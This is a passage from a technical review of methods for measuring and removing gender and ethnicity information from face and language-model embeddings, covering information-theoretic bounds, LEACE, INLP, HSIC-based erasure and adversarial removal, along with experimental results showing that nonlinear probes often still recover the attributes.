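The guaranteed minimum is often far below the actual amount of information. An accuracy of 75% guarantees at least 0.19 bits, but the embeddings in the earlier example allowed 75% accuracy and contained 0.5 bits. Accuracy doesn't reflect that an observer would know which half of the guesses were certain.

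A removal claim requires an upper bound on the information in the embedding, which probe scores can't provide. If someone could show that an embedding contains at most 0.01 bits of information about gender, the same inequality would limit every probe, including those not yet invented, to a balanced accuracy of about 56%.

### A probe at chance is not evidence of absence

A successful probe proves that the attribute leaks, but a failure proves nothing without further assumptions. The deliberately weak perceptron described earlier scored 50.0% for gender, which puts a lower bound of zero bits on the gender information in the embeddings. The properly built one scored 70.4% on the same embeddings, which raises the bound to 0.12 bits and shows that the information was also there when the weak one was tested.

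If several strong probes fail after training on millions of images, that is some evidence that the embedding no longer carries the attribute. This inference assumes that any remaining trace has a form that one of those probes can learn from that much data. Researchers can check that the same probes succeed on unprotected embeddings, which rules out simple faults such as mislabelled training data. The check doesn't fully support the assumption, because a removal method may change the form in which the embedding carries the attribute.

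### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited data and computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this observer with one who may use only a chosen family 𝒱 of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can reach:

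$$H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(C\mid R)\right].$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing the embedding reduces this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to C)=H_{\mathcal V}(C)-H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid R),$$

where H_𝒱(C) is the lowest loss without the embedding. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. It is zero whenever R and C are independent, but it can also be zero when they are not.

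Encryption is the most extreme example. Xu and colleagues consider text encrypted with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt, and the same argument applies to an embedding. The ciphertext and the public key together determine the embedding, so an observer with unlimited computing power could recover it by trying every possibility. The ciphertext therefore has as much mutual information with gender as the original embedding. But as long as the cipher is secure, the usable information is close to zero for anyone without the private key. Decryption increases the usable information, although no processing of R can increase the mutual information.

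An embedding is strictly blind to an attribute only if the mutual information between them is zero. Privacy against realistic attackers requires only that usable information be close to zero for every predictor an attacker could run. There are far more of these predictors than the handful of probes in a typical study, and better computers add to them. With encryption, there is reason to think they would all fail, because breaking the cipher would mean solving a mathematical problem that is believed to be hard. No comparable argument supports the usual removal methods, so their privacy claims rest on the probes tried.

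Researchers who study language models have argued over whether a probe measures mutual information or usable information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues argue in *Conditional probing* (2021) that it measures usable information. They point out that if every distinct sentence were replaced with a unique serial number, the numbers would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's vectors do, but would be useless to a probe. The same would be true of serial numbers for faces.

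Hewitt and colleagues also offer a way to measure what an embedding adds to a known cue. They train one probe on the cue alone and another on the cue and the embedding, then subtract the first score from the second. If the cue were hair length, the difference would show how much the embedding reveals about gender beyond what hair length reveals.

For a restricted family, a failed probe can sometimes justify an upper bound. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information measured on N independent examples differs from the true value by at most

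$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\quad\text{nats}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) The term ℜ_N grows with the flexibility of the family, and B limits how extreme the predicted log-probabilities can be. Take one image of each of the 8,631 people in the VGGFace2 training set, a confidence of 95%, and predictors that never give a class less than 1%. The second term alone is then about 0.39 bits, a large margin for a one-bit attribute. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in the family on the data, which training a neural network does not ensure.

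### Neural estimators

Some researchers skip the probe and estimate mutual information directly with a neural network. The best-known estimator is MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator). It uses the fact that mutual information is the divergence between the distribution of real pairs, each an embedding with its own label, and the distribution of pairs with shuffled labels. A network T takes a pair and outputs a number. Training adjusts T to make the following quantity as large as possible:

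$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[T\right]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right].$$

For any fixed T, this expression is at most the mutual information in nats, provided the averages are exact. On a limited sample, a flexible network can memorise which pairs are real and push the estimate above the true value.

*How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) used MINE to measure how much face embeddings reveal about attributes and identity. *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition* (2021) divided the estimate by the attribute's entropy to get a score between 0 and 1, which makes attributes with different numbers of classes easier to compare. *AttriBE* (2026) applies the method to whole-body embeddings, for gender, body mass index and camera angle, and averages several runs from different starting points because the estimates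 vary.

CLUB (Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound) is meant to provide the missing ceiling:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\ln p(C\mid R)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[\ln p(C\mid R)\right].$$

CLUB is an upper bound on mutual information when it is computed with the true probabilities p. Because p is unknown, researchers use a network's predictions q instead, and whether the bound still holds depends on how good the network is. If the network learns nothing and always answers 50%, the two terms cancel and the estimate is zero whatever the embedding contains, which is the same way a bad probe fails.

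In *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*, Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis used this estimator to hide gender. They calculated how each pixel of a photograph affected the estimate, then changed every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction lowered the estimate. They then retrained three ordinary classifiers on the ArcFace embeddings of the altered photographs. Average balanced accuracy for gender fell from 85.0% to 75.9% on the LFW dataset, from 93.4% to 87.0% on AgeDB and from 94.6% to 76.5% on ColorFeret. By Fano's inequality, the lower scores still imply that the embeddings contain at least 0.20 to 0.44 bits of information about gender, depending on the dataset, although the scores may be inflated if pictures of the same person appeared in both training and test data.

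Larger changes to the pixels, though meant to hide gender, helped retrained classifiers predict it better than they had from the untouched photographs. Rezgui and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had learned to recognise the added noise. This is plausible because the method uses each person's true gender label to compute the noise.

Published estimates of the information in an embedding can also be checked against accuracy. Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024) report both, along with the attribute's entropy, in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, the original study of DVPF. Fano's inequality gives the least information compatible with a given accuracy. A companion inequality gives the lowest accuracy the best possible classifier can have with a given amount of information, because that classifier errs on at most H(C | R)/2 of cases, where H(C | R) is the conditional entropy in bits.

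| Embeddings and attribute | Entropy | Estimated information | Measured accuracy | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, race on FairFace | 2.52 bits | 2.35–2.42 bits | 75–77% | If the estimate is right, a classifier with at least 91% accuracy exists |
| Protected, gender on Morph | 0.62 bits | 0.41 bits | 84.7% | If the estimate is right, a classifier with at least 89% accuracy exists |
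| Protected, race on Morph | 0.93 bits | 0.38 bits | 99.7% | At least 0.89 bits remain |

The FairFace estimate is probably too high, because FairFace's race labels began as crowd workers' votes and no classifier is likely to match them 91% of the time. The estimate for race on Morph is certainly too low as a measure of leakage, because a classifier that is right 99.7% of the time has recovered nearly all of the information. For gender on Morph, the classifier did no better than always guessing the majority gender. Either it missed information in the embedding or the estimate is too high, and the two figures alone don't show which.

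### What a finite sample cannot establish

Better estimators would not remove every problem, because the size of the sample limits them all. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that if N is at least 50, the bound it reports will, with probability at least 96%, be no larger than

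$$2\ln N+5\quad\text{nats}.$$

The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If a source produces N values without a repeat, it might have an unlimited supply of values or only a few times N² of them. The sample looks much the same in both cases, so a procedure that must be right for every source can't give a higher estimate of the information than the smaller supply allows. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, express the limit as the number of samples needed, which grows exponentially with the mutual information.

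This limit hardly matters for gender or ethnicity. With 8,631 samples it is about 33 bits, far above the 1 or 2 bits that either attribute carries. It matters for the information an embedding keeps about the whole image, which could be hundreds of bits. A procedure would need about 10²⁹ images to guarantee 200 bits.

An embedding can't leak more information about any attribute than it keeps about the image, so a limit on the information kept also covers attributes nobody thought to test. For encoders that add random noise of a known form, as DVPF's does, Razeghi and colleagues show how to compute an upper bound on this information from the noise, without training a probe. But the bound is impractical for certifying that one attribute has been removed. Guaranteeing at most 0.01 bits of leakage this way would require the embedding to keep at most 0.01 bits about the image, while identifying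 one of the 3,531 people in IJB-C takes up to 11.8 bits.

Supporting a removal claim is harder, because it requires showing that the embedding contains little information about the attribute. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate between 0 and 1, divided into a million equal stripes. Odd stripes contain only women and even stripes only men. Anyone who knows the pattern can read gender perfectly, so the mutual information is one bit. But in a sample of 10,000 labelled people, almost everyone would be alone in a stripe, and the labels would look random. Enough data would reveal the pattern, but narrower stripes would require more.

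*BET on Independence* (2016) describes a family of distributions in which two variables depend on each other completely yet look arbitrarily close to independent. Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020) proved a general version in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*. They measured dependence as the squared difference between the joint density of two variables and the density they would have if independent, added up over all values. Their theorem covers any sample size and any test that wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time. If one variable is continuous, then for any small enough amount of dependence, there is a distribution with exactly that amount for which the test reports dependence barely more than 5% of the time. This holds even if the other variable has only two values, as gender labels do.

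The same theorem also shows that for each such distribution, some test can detect the dependence from a moderate sample, but only if it is designed for that particular pattern. Berrett and colleagues therefore assume that the dependence is smooth, which in the example would mean that the stripes can't be too narrow. They then construct a single test that works against every remaining alternative.

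Smoothness is a more reasonable assumption for some methods than for others. TEMPER applies a linear map to the embedding and rescales the result, and neither step would create fine stripes from a smooth distribution. Encryption deliberately creates a pattern much like those stripes. A deep nonlinear transform could fall anywhere between the two.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

Another common measure has the smoothness assumption built in. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to train a removal method. The criterion searches for a function of the embedding and a function of the label whose values rise and fall together. If both had to be linear, the search would find only ordinary correlations. HSIC allows curved functions from two families, each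 defined by a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two inputs are. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the covariances of the successive best-matched pairs of functions, then

$$\text{HSIC}=\sum_i\sigma_i^2.$$

To estimate it from n people, the researcher fills a matrix K with the similarities between their embeddings and a matrix L with the similarities between their labels, for example 1 for the same label and 0 for different ones. The estimate is

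$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH),\qquad H=\mathbf{I}-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where H subtracts the averages. With equal numbers of women and men, this simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\left(\sum_{\text{same gender}}K_{ij}-\sum_{\text{different gender}}K_{ij}\right),$$

so the estimate is large if embeddings of the same gender resemble each other more than embeddings of different genders do.

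If the kernels are "characteristic", true HSIC is zero only when the embedding and the label are independent. A kernel is characteristic if, for any two different distributions, at least one function in its family has different averages under them. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖r−r′‖²/2w²), is characteristic. So if women's and men's embeddings have different distributions, some function in its family has a higher average for one gender. That function covaries with the label, so HSIC is above zero. A linear kernel compares only the average embeddings, so it would give zero if men's embeddings formed a ring around women's with the same centre.

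A small measured value is harder to interpret because it depends on the kernel width w. For example, the embeddings of two women and two men might form two tight, widely separated pairs. The pairs may be split by gender, or each may contain one woman and one man.

| Kernel width | Pairs of the same gender | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two distances | 0.25 | 0 |
| Much too narrow | 0.125 | 0.125 |
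| Much too wide | 0 | 0 |

If the kernel is too narrow, each embedding resembles only itself, and the estimate is 1/(2n) regardless of how the labels are arranged. If the kernel is too wide, all embeddings look alike. Only the intermediate width distinguishes the two cases.

The narrow kernel also shows that the estimate can be above zero when there is no dependence, so researchers compare it with the values they get after shuffling the labels. Akbari and colleagues explain that the functions must also be smooth, because with a finite sample a jagged enough function would fit even independent data. But this restriction hides the narrow stripes. A Gaussian kernel of ordinary width averages over neighbouring stripes, so the true HSIC is positive but far too small to distinguish from chance variation, even though an attacker who knew the pattern could identify everyone's gender.

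## Why removing linear traces leaves the attribute readable

A linear predictor multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and LEACE change embeddings so that linear predictors can't learn the attribute, and for LEACE there is a proof that they can't. But a neural network predicts gender from face embeddings about as well after either method as before.

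### Projecting out one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP for embeddings of words and texts. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, which gives a vector of weights w, and then subtracts from every embedding x its component along w:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

The classifier now gives everyone the same score, because w·x′ is always zero. But a new classifier trained on the changed embeddings can often predict the attribute from another direction. The researcher projects out that direction too, and repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than guessing the majority class.

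Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the embeddings of 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. Before removal, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The researchers had expected this because they designed INLP to work only against linear classifiers.

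INLP can also destroy information unrelated to the attribute. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is a trait unrelated to gender that is +1 or −1 at random. The second is the trait plus gender, coded as +1 for women and −1 for men. Subtracting the first number from the second gives gender, so a linear classifier learns weights proportional to (−1, 1). Projecting out this direction makes both numbers equal to the trait plus half of gender. Women still have a higher average than men, so a second classifier finds another direction. Projecting that out sets both numbers to zero, which removes the trait along with gender.

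The second round was necessary because the classifier's direction differed from the line between the two groups' averages. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues projected out the difference between the averages instead. On word embeddings, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

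### LEACE and its theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest change that makes the averages equal, measured by the mean squared distance between the old and new embeddings. It needs no training, only averages and covariances. For an attribute with two classes, the general formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

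where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, assumed invertible. The fraction is a linear score for the attribute that takes the correlations between coordinates into account. LEACE moves each embedding along δ by the amount of this score, after which both classes have the average μ.

In the two-number example, LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first:

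| Method | What remains of the two numbers | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | 0 and 0 | 3 |
| Projecting out the difference between averages | trait and 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | trait and trait | 1 |

INLP can remove many more dimensions than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to remove part of speech, which had 18 categories, from the embeddings of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing the majority class would.

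The theorem states that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the average embedding is the same for every class. A loss is convex in the prediction if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses, as is true of log loss and squared error.

Equal averages are sufficient because of convexity. Let R be the embedding, C the attribute, and b + WR a linear prediction. Replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their class can't increase the expected loss, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction for the average embedding. If every class has the average μ, then

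$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(b+WR,\,C)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(b+W\mu,\,C)\right],$$

and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess.

Equal averages are also necessary. Suppose a logistic probe for gender starts with zero weights and gives everyone a probability π of being a woman, equal to the share of women. The slope of its log loss with respect to the weights is π(1−π)(μ₀ − μ₁), where μ₁ is the women's average embedding and μ₀ the men's. If the averages differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small weight in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

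### An attribute hidden in a product

An embedding can completely determine an attribute even when the average embedding is the same for every value of that attribute. This happens, for example, when an embedding again has two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random and independent of the other, and the attribute is their product.

| First number | Second number | Attribute | Guess +1 only if the sum exceeds 1 |
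|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | right |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | wrong |

The average embedding is (0, 0) for both values of the attribute. By the theorem, a logistic probe can do no better than zero weights, so it gives each class a probability of 50%, with a log loss of 1 bit. LEACE leaves these embeddings unchanged because the averages are already equal. But the product of the embedding's two numbers determines the attribute exactly, so the embedding still contains the full bit of information.

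The last column of the table shows a rule that is linear except for a cutoff. Set by hand, it classifies three of the four points correctly even though the embeddings satisfy the theorem, because the theorem's guarantee covers expected loss, not accuracy. If a logistic probe used the sum minus 1 as its score, it would give the point (−1, −1) only a 4.7% probability of its true class. This one confident error would raise the average log loss to 1.44 bits, so training to reduce log loss moves the probe away from the rule. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined protection by accuracy, and by that definition these embeddings are not protected even against linear classifiers.

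The gap between loss and accuracy can be even wider. For example, a linear score could be 0 for all men, +1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so the score doesn't help lower a convex loss. But a cutoff at 0.5 classifies all the men and 90% of the women correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. The area under the curve is 0.9, since a random woman scores higher than a random man 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about LEACE, that some linear scores can still rank people by group better than chance when the group averages are equal.

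### The test on faces

Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to ArcFace embeddings, both at full length and after reducing them to their leading principal components, which requires no attribute labels. They then trained new probes on the resulting embeddings. The table gives balanced accuracy for the linear probe (logistic regression) and the multilayer perceptron.

| Embeddings | Gender, linear | Gender, perceptron | Ethnicity, linear | Ethnicity, perceptron |
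|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, 512 numbers | 65.1% | 95.8% | 41.2% | 90.0% |
| LEACE | 48.0% | 96.0% | 26.0% | 89.5% |
| 128 components | 54.5% | 93.4% | 33.5% | 86.5% |
| 128 components and LEACE | 48.7% | 93.3% | 25.4% | 85.3% |
| 42 components | 53.9% | 68.2% | 29.1% | 44.4% |
| 42 components and LEACE | 47.4% | 67.5% | 25.5% | 41.1% |
| 22 components | 52.3% | 55.8% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| 22 components and LEACE | 48.7% | 55.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

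LEACE made the group averages on the training data agree to about 13 decimal places, as the theorem guarantees. On new people, the linear probe's accuracy for gender fell to 48.0%, and reversing its answers would have given only 52.0%. But the perceptron remained about as accurate as before. Once the embeddings had been shortened, adding LEACE changed its accuracy by at most 1 percentage point for gender and 4 for ethnicity. INLP had the same weakness. After 20 rounds, the linear probe scored 49.5% for gender, while the best probe scored 95.8%.

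Gender probably stays readable because, even before LEACE, the linear probe could not use most of what a probe can learn about gender from the embeddings. On the unprotected embeddings, the linear probe predicted gender with 65.1% accuracy and the perceptron with 95.8%. By Fano's inequality, these accuracies imply at least 0.07 and 0.75 bits of information about gender, respectively. LEACE also changes the embeddings little. It removes one of 512 directions for gender and at most three for four ethnic groups, so embeddings that were close together mostly stay close. A vote among the 51 nearest neighbours predicted gender with 95.5% accuracy before LEACE and 95.4% after it.

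Linear erasure of these embeddings gives no useful protection against someone who steals them, because the thief can train a multilayer perceptron as easily as a logistic regression, and the perceptron can still read the attribute.

### When a linear guarantee is enough

The guarantee holds exactly if the recipient of the embeddings applies only a linear model. For example, a company might restrict the software that uses its embeddings to linear regression. The regression's average score is then the same for women and men, whatever weights it learns and however much data it is trained on.

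The model must be linear throughout, though. Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover the erased attribute from the probabilities that a multiclass logistic regression outputs. Face recognition systems often rescale embeddings to length 1, which is also nonlinear. If women's and men's embeddings differ in length after erasure, rescaling can make their averages differ again.

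The averages must also be equal in the population where the recipient uses the model, because equality over everyone does not imply equality within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a dataset covering many professions, where a linear classifier might fail to predict gender overall but succeed among the nurses. In the product example, likewise, the second number equals the attribute among people whose first number is +1.

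Belrose and colleagues found a sign of this when they erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the accuracy gap between women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap grew to 0.158. The classifier still treated women and men in the same profession differently, even though their averages were equal over the whole dataset.

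### Linear erasure in a kernel's space

One way to go beyond linear predictors is to add nonlinear features to the embedding and erase the attribute from the expanded set. A kernel does this without computing each feature individually. For two numbers, a kernel of degree 2 covers x₁, x₂, their squares and the product x₁x₂. Erasing the attribute in this space would solve the product example, because the product is now one of the features and its average differs between the classes.

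The same trick fails if the attribute is the product of three random signs. Every feature of degree 1 or 2 then has the same average in both classes, so a kernel eraser of degree 2 removes nothing, while a probe with features of degree 3 can predict the attribute exactly. A higher-degree eraser fails in the same way when the attribute is a product of more signs than its degree.

Erasure with a Gaussian kernel can also leave the attribute readable. It computes the kernel's features from the original embedding and then deletes some directions from them. The attacker receives the altered features and can compute new, nonlinear features from those. Although equal averages of all the original features would imply that the classes have the same distribution, Akbari and colleagues explain that equal averages of the altered features protect only against predictors that are linear in that kernel's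 space.

Gender also remained readable in experiments with kernel methods. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), erasure hid gender reasonably well from predictors that used the same kernel as the eraser, but other nonlinear predictors still recovered it. Öztürk and colleagues tested fair kernel PCA, which shortens embeddings while trying to equalise the groups' averages in a kernel's space. The perceptron predicted gender with 68.1% accuracy from the 42 dimensions this produced with a Gaussian kernel, and with 68.2% accuracy from 42 ordinary principal components.

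Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that nobody can feasibly hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information in the embeddings, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an embedding might hold the attribute in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find it.

### Aiming for full independence

Two methods from 2026 try to make the protected embedding independent of the attribute, rather than only equalise its averages across groups. Both measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, with characteristic kernels, is zero only when the two are independent. They apply HSIC to the protected embedding, so the measure also covers nonlinear features that an attacker might compute from it.

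In Obliviator, published in March 2026, Akbari and colleagues alternate between two steps. In the first, they train a neural network to turn the current embedding Xᵢ into a new one, R, by minimising

$$\text{HSIC}(R,C)-\tau_x\,\text{HSIC}(R,X)-\tau_i\,\text{HSIC}(R,X_i)-\tau_y\,\text{HSIC}(R,Y).$$

The first term penalises dependence on the attribute C. The others reward dependence on the original embedding X, the current embedding and, if labels are available, the task Y that the embedding must still support. The weights τ set the importance of each.

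The second step rearranges what the network has kept by searching for functions of R that vary strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y but have no measured covariance with the attribute. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round. Akbari and colleagues use many rounds because a network trained in one go tends to discard weaker traces of useful information while it removes the attribute.

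Obliviator was tested on language-model embeddings from three datasets. One contains biographies labelled with gender and profession, and the other two contain tweets whose dialect stands in for the writer's race. On BERT embeddings, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to close to that of always guessing the most common class. With the best earlier method, classifiers still exceeded that baseline by 8 to 12 percentage points on ordinary BERT embeddings, and by 12 to 14 points on BERT embeddings fine-tuned for the task.

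Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler design, published in October. An encoder network turns the original embedding X into a protected one, R. A decoder then tries to reconstruct X from R and the person's true attribute label. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a weight times HSIC(R, C). Since the decoder gets the attribute separately, the encoder has no need to store it in R, but it must store everything else that the reconstruction requires. (The decoder also makes it possible to test R by reconstructing embeddings with a different label.)

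Their main theorem is about the ideal outcome of this training. It assumes that an embedding is a fixed function of the attribute and of a second factor U, which contains everything else and is independent of the attribute, and that different combinations of the two always give different embeddings. If R is independent of the attribute and the reconstruction is perfect, then R keeps as much information about X as any deterministic representation independent of the attribute can. For discrete variables, the argument fits on one line:

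$$I(X;R)=H(R)=H(R\mid C)=H(X\mid C).$$

The first equality holds because the encoder computes R from X without randomness, and the second because R is independent of C. The third holds because, once C is known, X and R determine each other. Any other representation R′ that is independent of C has entropy H(R′ | C), which can't exceed H(X | C).

The theorem proves that nothing useful is lost, but it assumes that the attribute is gone. Simai and colleagues state that training is not guaranteed to reach either independence or perfect reconstruction, because it works with finite samples and may stop at a poor solution. A low HSIC on a sample does not establish independence either, as the example of the narrow stripes showed. Simai and colleagues also call the independence of U and C an idealisation. If other information in the embedding is related to gender, no method can keep all of it and still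 remove gender completely. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused correspondingly small losses.

Their experiments also used language-model embeddings. On the biographies, they compared the two methods where newly trained classifiers predicted gender with about the same accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
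|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues describe 56% as approximately chance on this dataset, so the BERT result is close to complete erasure, as measured by their classifiers. The LLaMA result is not, because gender accuracy is still about 7 points higher. The conditional autoencoder kept more information about profession than Obliviator in all four comparisons, although it never used profession labels. But the dataset has only 28 professions, whereas a protected face embedding would have to distinguish thousands of people.

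## Why a classifier trained alongside the encoder cannot certify removal

Adversarial removal uses a classifier to measure how much an embedding depends on an attribute, whereas Obliviator uses a formula, HSIC. The classifier learns to predict the attribute while the encoder learns to make it fail, and by the end of training the classifier often does no better than chance. Chance-level accuracy here is poor evidence of removal, because a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings can often still predict the attribute.

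### How adversarial removal works

Training alternates between two steps. The researcher first keeps the encoder fixed and trains the classifier to predict the attribute from the current embeddings, then keeps the classifier fixed and changes the encoder so that the classifier does worse. Another objective, such as telling people apart, keeps the encoder from discarding everything. TEMPER and similar methods train a transform of finished embeddings in the same way.

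Let q(c | R) be the probability that the classifier gives to class c after receiving the embedding R. The first step lowers the classifier's log loss. In the older form of the second step, the encoder raises that same loss by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(C\mid R)\right],$$

where the privacy weight λ sets the importance of hiding the attribute. Many implementations merge the two steps with a gradient reversal layer. It passes the embedding to the classifier unchanged but multiplies the correction that flows back to the encoder by −λ.

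Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, argue that a high loss is the wrong goal. Suppose an attribute has three classes and the first is correct. The predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same log loss, but the first is more informative because it favours one wrong class over the other. With two classes, the loss is highest when the classifier is confidently wrong about everyone, and an attacker could then simply reverse its answers. Roy and Boddeti therefore train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the prediction, by minimising

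$$L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(q(\cdot\mid R))\right].$$

Entropy is highest when every class gets the same probability. Using entropy also lets the encoder learn from images without attribute labels. An even prediction is uninformative only if the classes are equally common, so TEMPER trains on batches with equal numbers of people from each class.

Switching from loss to entropy has not always reduced leakage. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) collects results from earlier papers in which accuracy for the hidden attribute on the Adult census data was 65% with entropy and 68% with loss. Accuracy was the same with both on German credit records (80%) and Yale B face photographs (57%).

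Öztürk and colleagues prove that the entropy form works if the classes are balanced and the classifier is always the best possible one for the current embeddings. The average entropy of its predictions then equals the conditional entropy H(C | R), so raising it lowers the mutual information by the same amount. But a classifier that answers 50% for everyone has the maximum entropy whatever the embeddings contain. A real co-trained classifier gets only a few updates between encoder changes (three per batch in TEMPER), so it may be far from the best possible one.

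The co-trained classifier's final score measures how well that one classifier, with its current weights, predicts the attribute from embeddings the encoder has been trained to make hard for it to classify. Like any probe's score, it sets no upper limit on the information in the embedding. It can also overestimate how well the attribute can be predicted for people outside the training data. In one simplified version of TEMPER, the co-trained classifier reached 55.4% for gender on its training batches, while new classifiers scored at most 51.2% on such people.

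### Recovering attributes from text encoders

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a co-trained classifier's score could be trusted. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A co-trained classifier tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age group (18–34, or 35 and over). The race labels were estimated from the writer's location and choice of words. Each class made up half of the data, so chance accuracy was 50%.

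By the end of training, the co-trained classifiers were within 4 percentage points of chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its embeddings.

| Encoder's task | Attribute | New classifier, no removal | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
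| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For race and sentiment, the co-trained classifier scored 49.0% and the new one scored 56.0% on the same tweets. Both had the same architecture and training tweets, but the new one had the advantage of learning from embeddings that no longer changed.

Overfitting does not explain the result, because the encoder had not removed the attribute even from the tweets it was trained on. New classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the rest scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the attribute had been removed. On a further 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier scored 59.7% for race. Some of the remaining information probably came from rare words, which the encoder had few chances to adjust to. Tweets that at least nine of ten new classifiers labelled correctly contained rarer words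 than tweets on which the classifiers were evenly split.

Elazar and Goldberg noted that another privacy study from the same year reported only the co-trained classifier's accuracy. They recommended checking every such result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

### The 2026 test on faces

Öztürk and colleagues found a larger gap on faces. They train TEMPER inside a variational autoencoder, which turns each embedding into a vector of means and a noise level for each coordinate. The autoencoder adds random noise to the means, then reconstructs the original embedding from the noisy means and a separate code for the attribute. The system stores only the original means, scaled to length 1.

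In an experimental variant, the encoder maximised the classifier's entropy on the noisy sample rather than on the stored embedding. After training, the researchers compared the co-trained classifier with new perceptrons, and the table gives their balanced accuracy for gender on IJB-C. The co-trained classifier received the means before scaling, as it had in training.

| Privacy weight λ | Co-trained, means | New, stored embedding | Co-trained, noisy sample | New, noisy sample |
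|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.8% | 84.5% | 51.5% | 75.6% |
| 100 | 50.1% | 71.1% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
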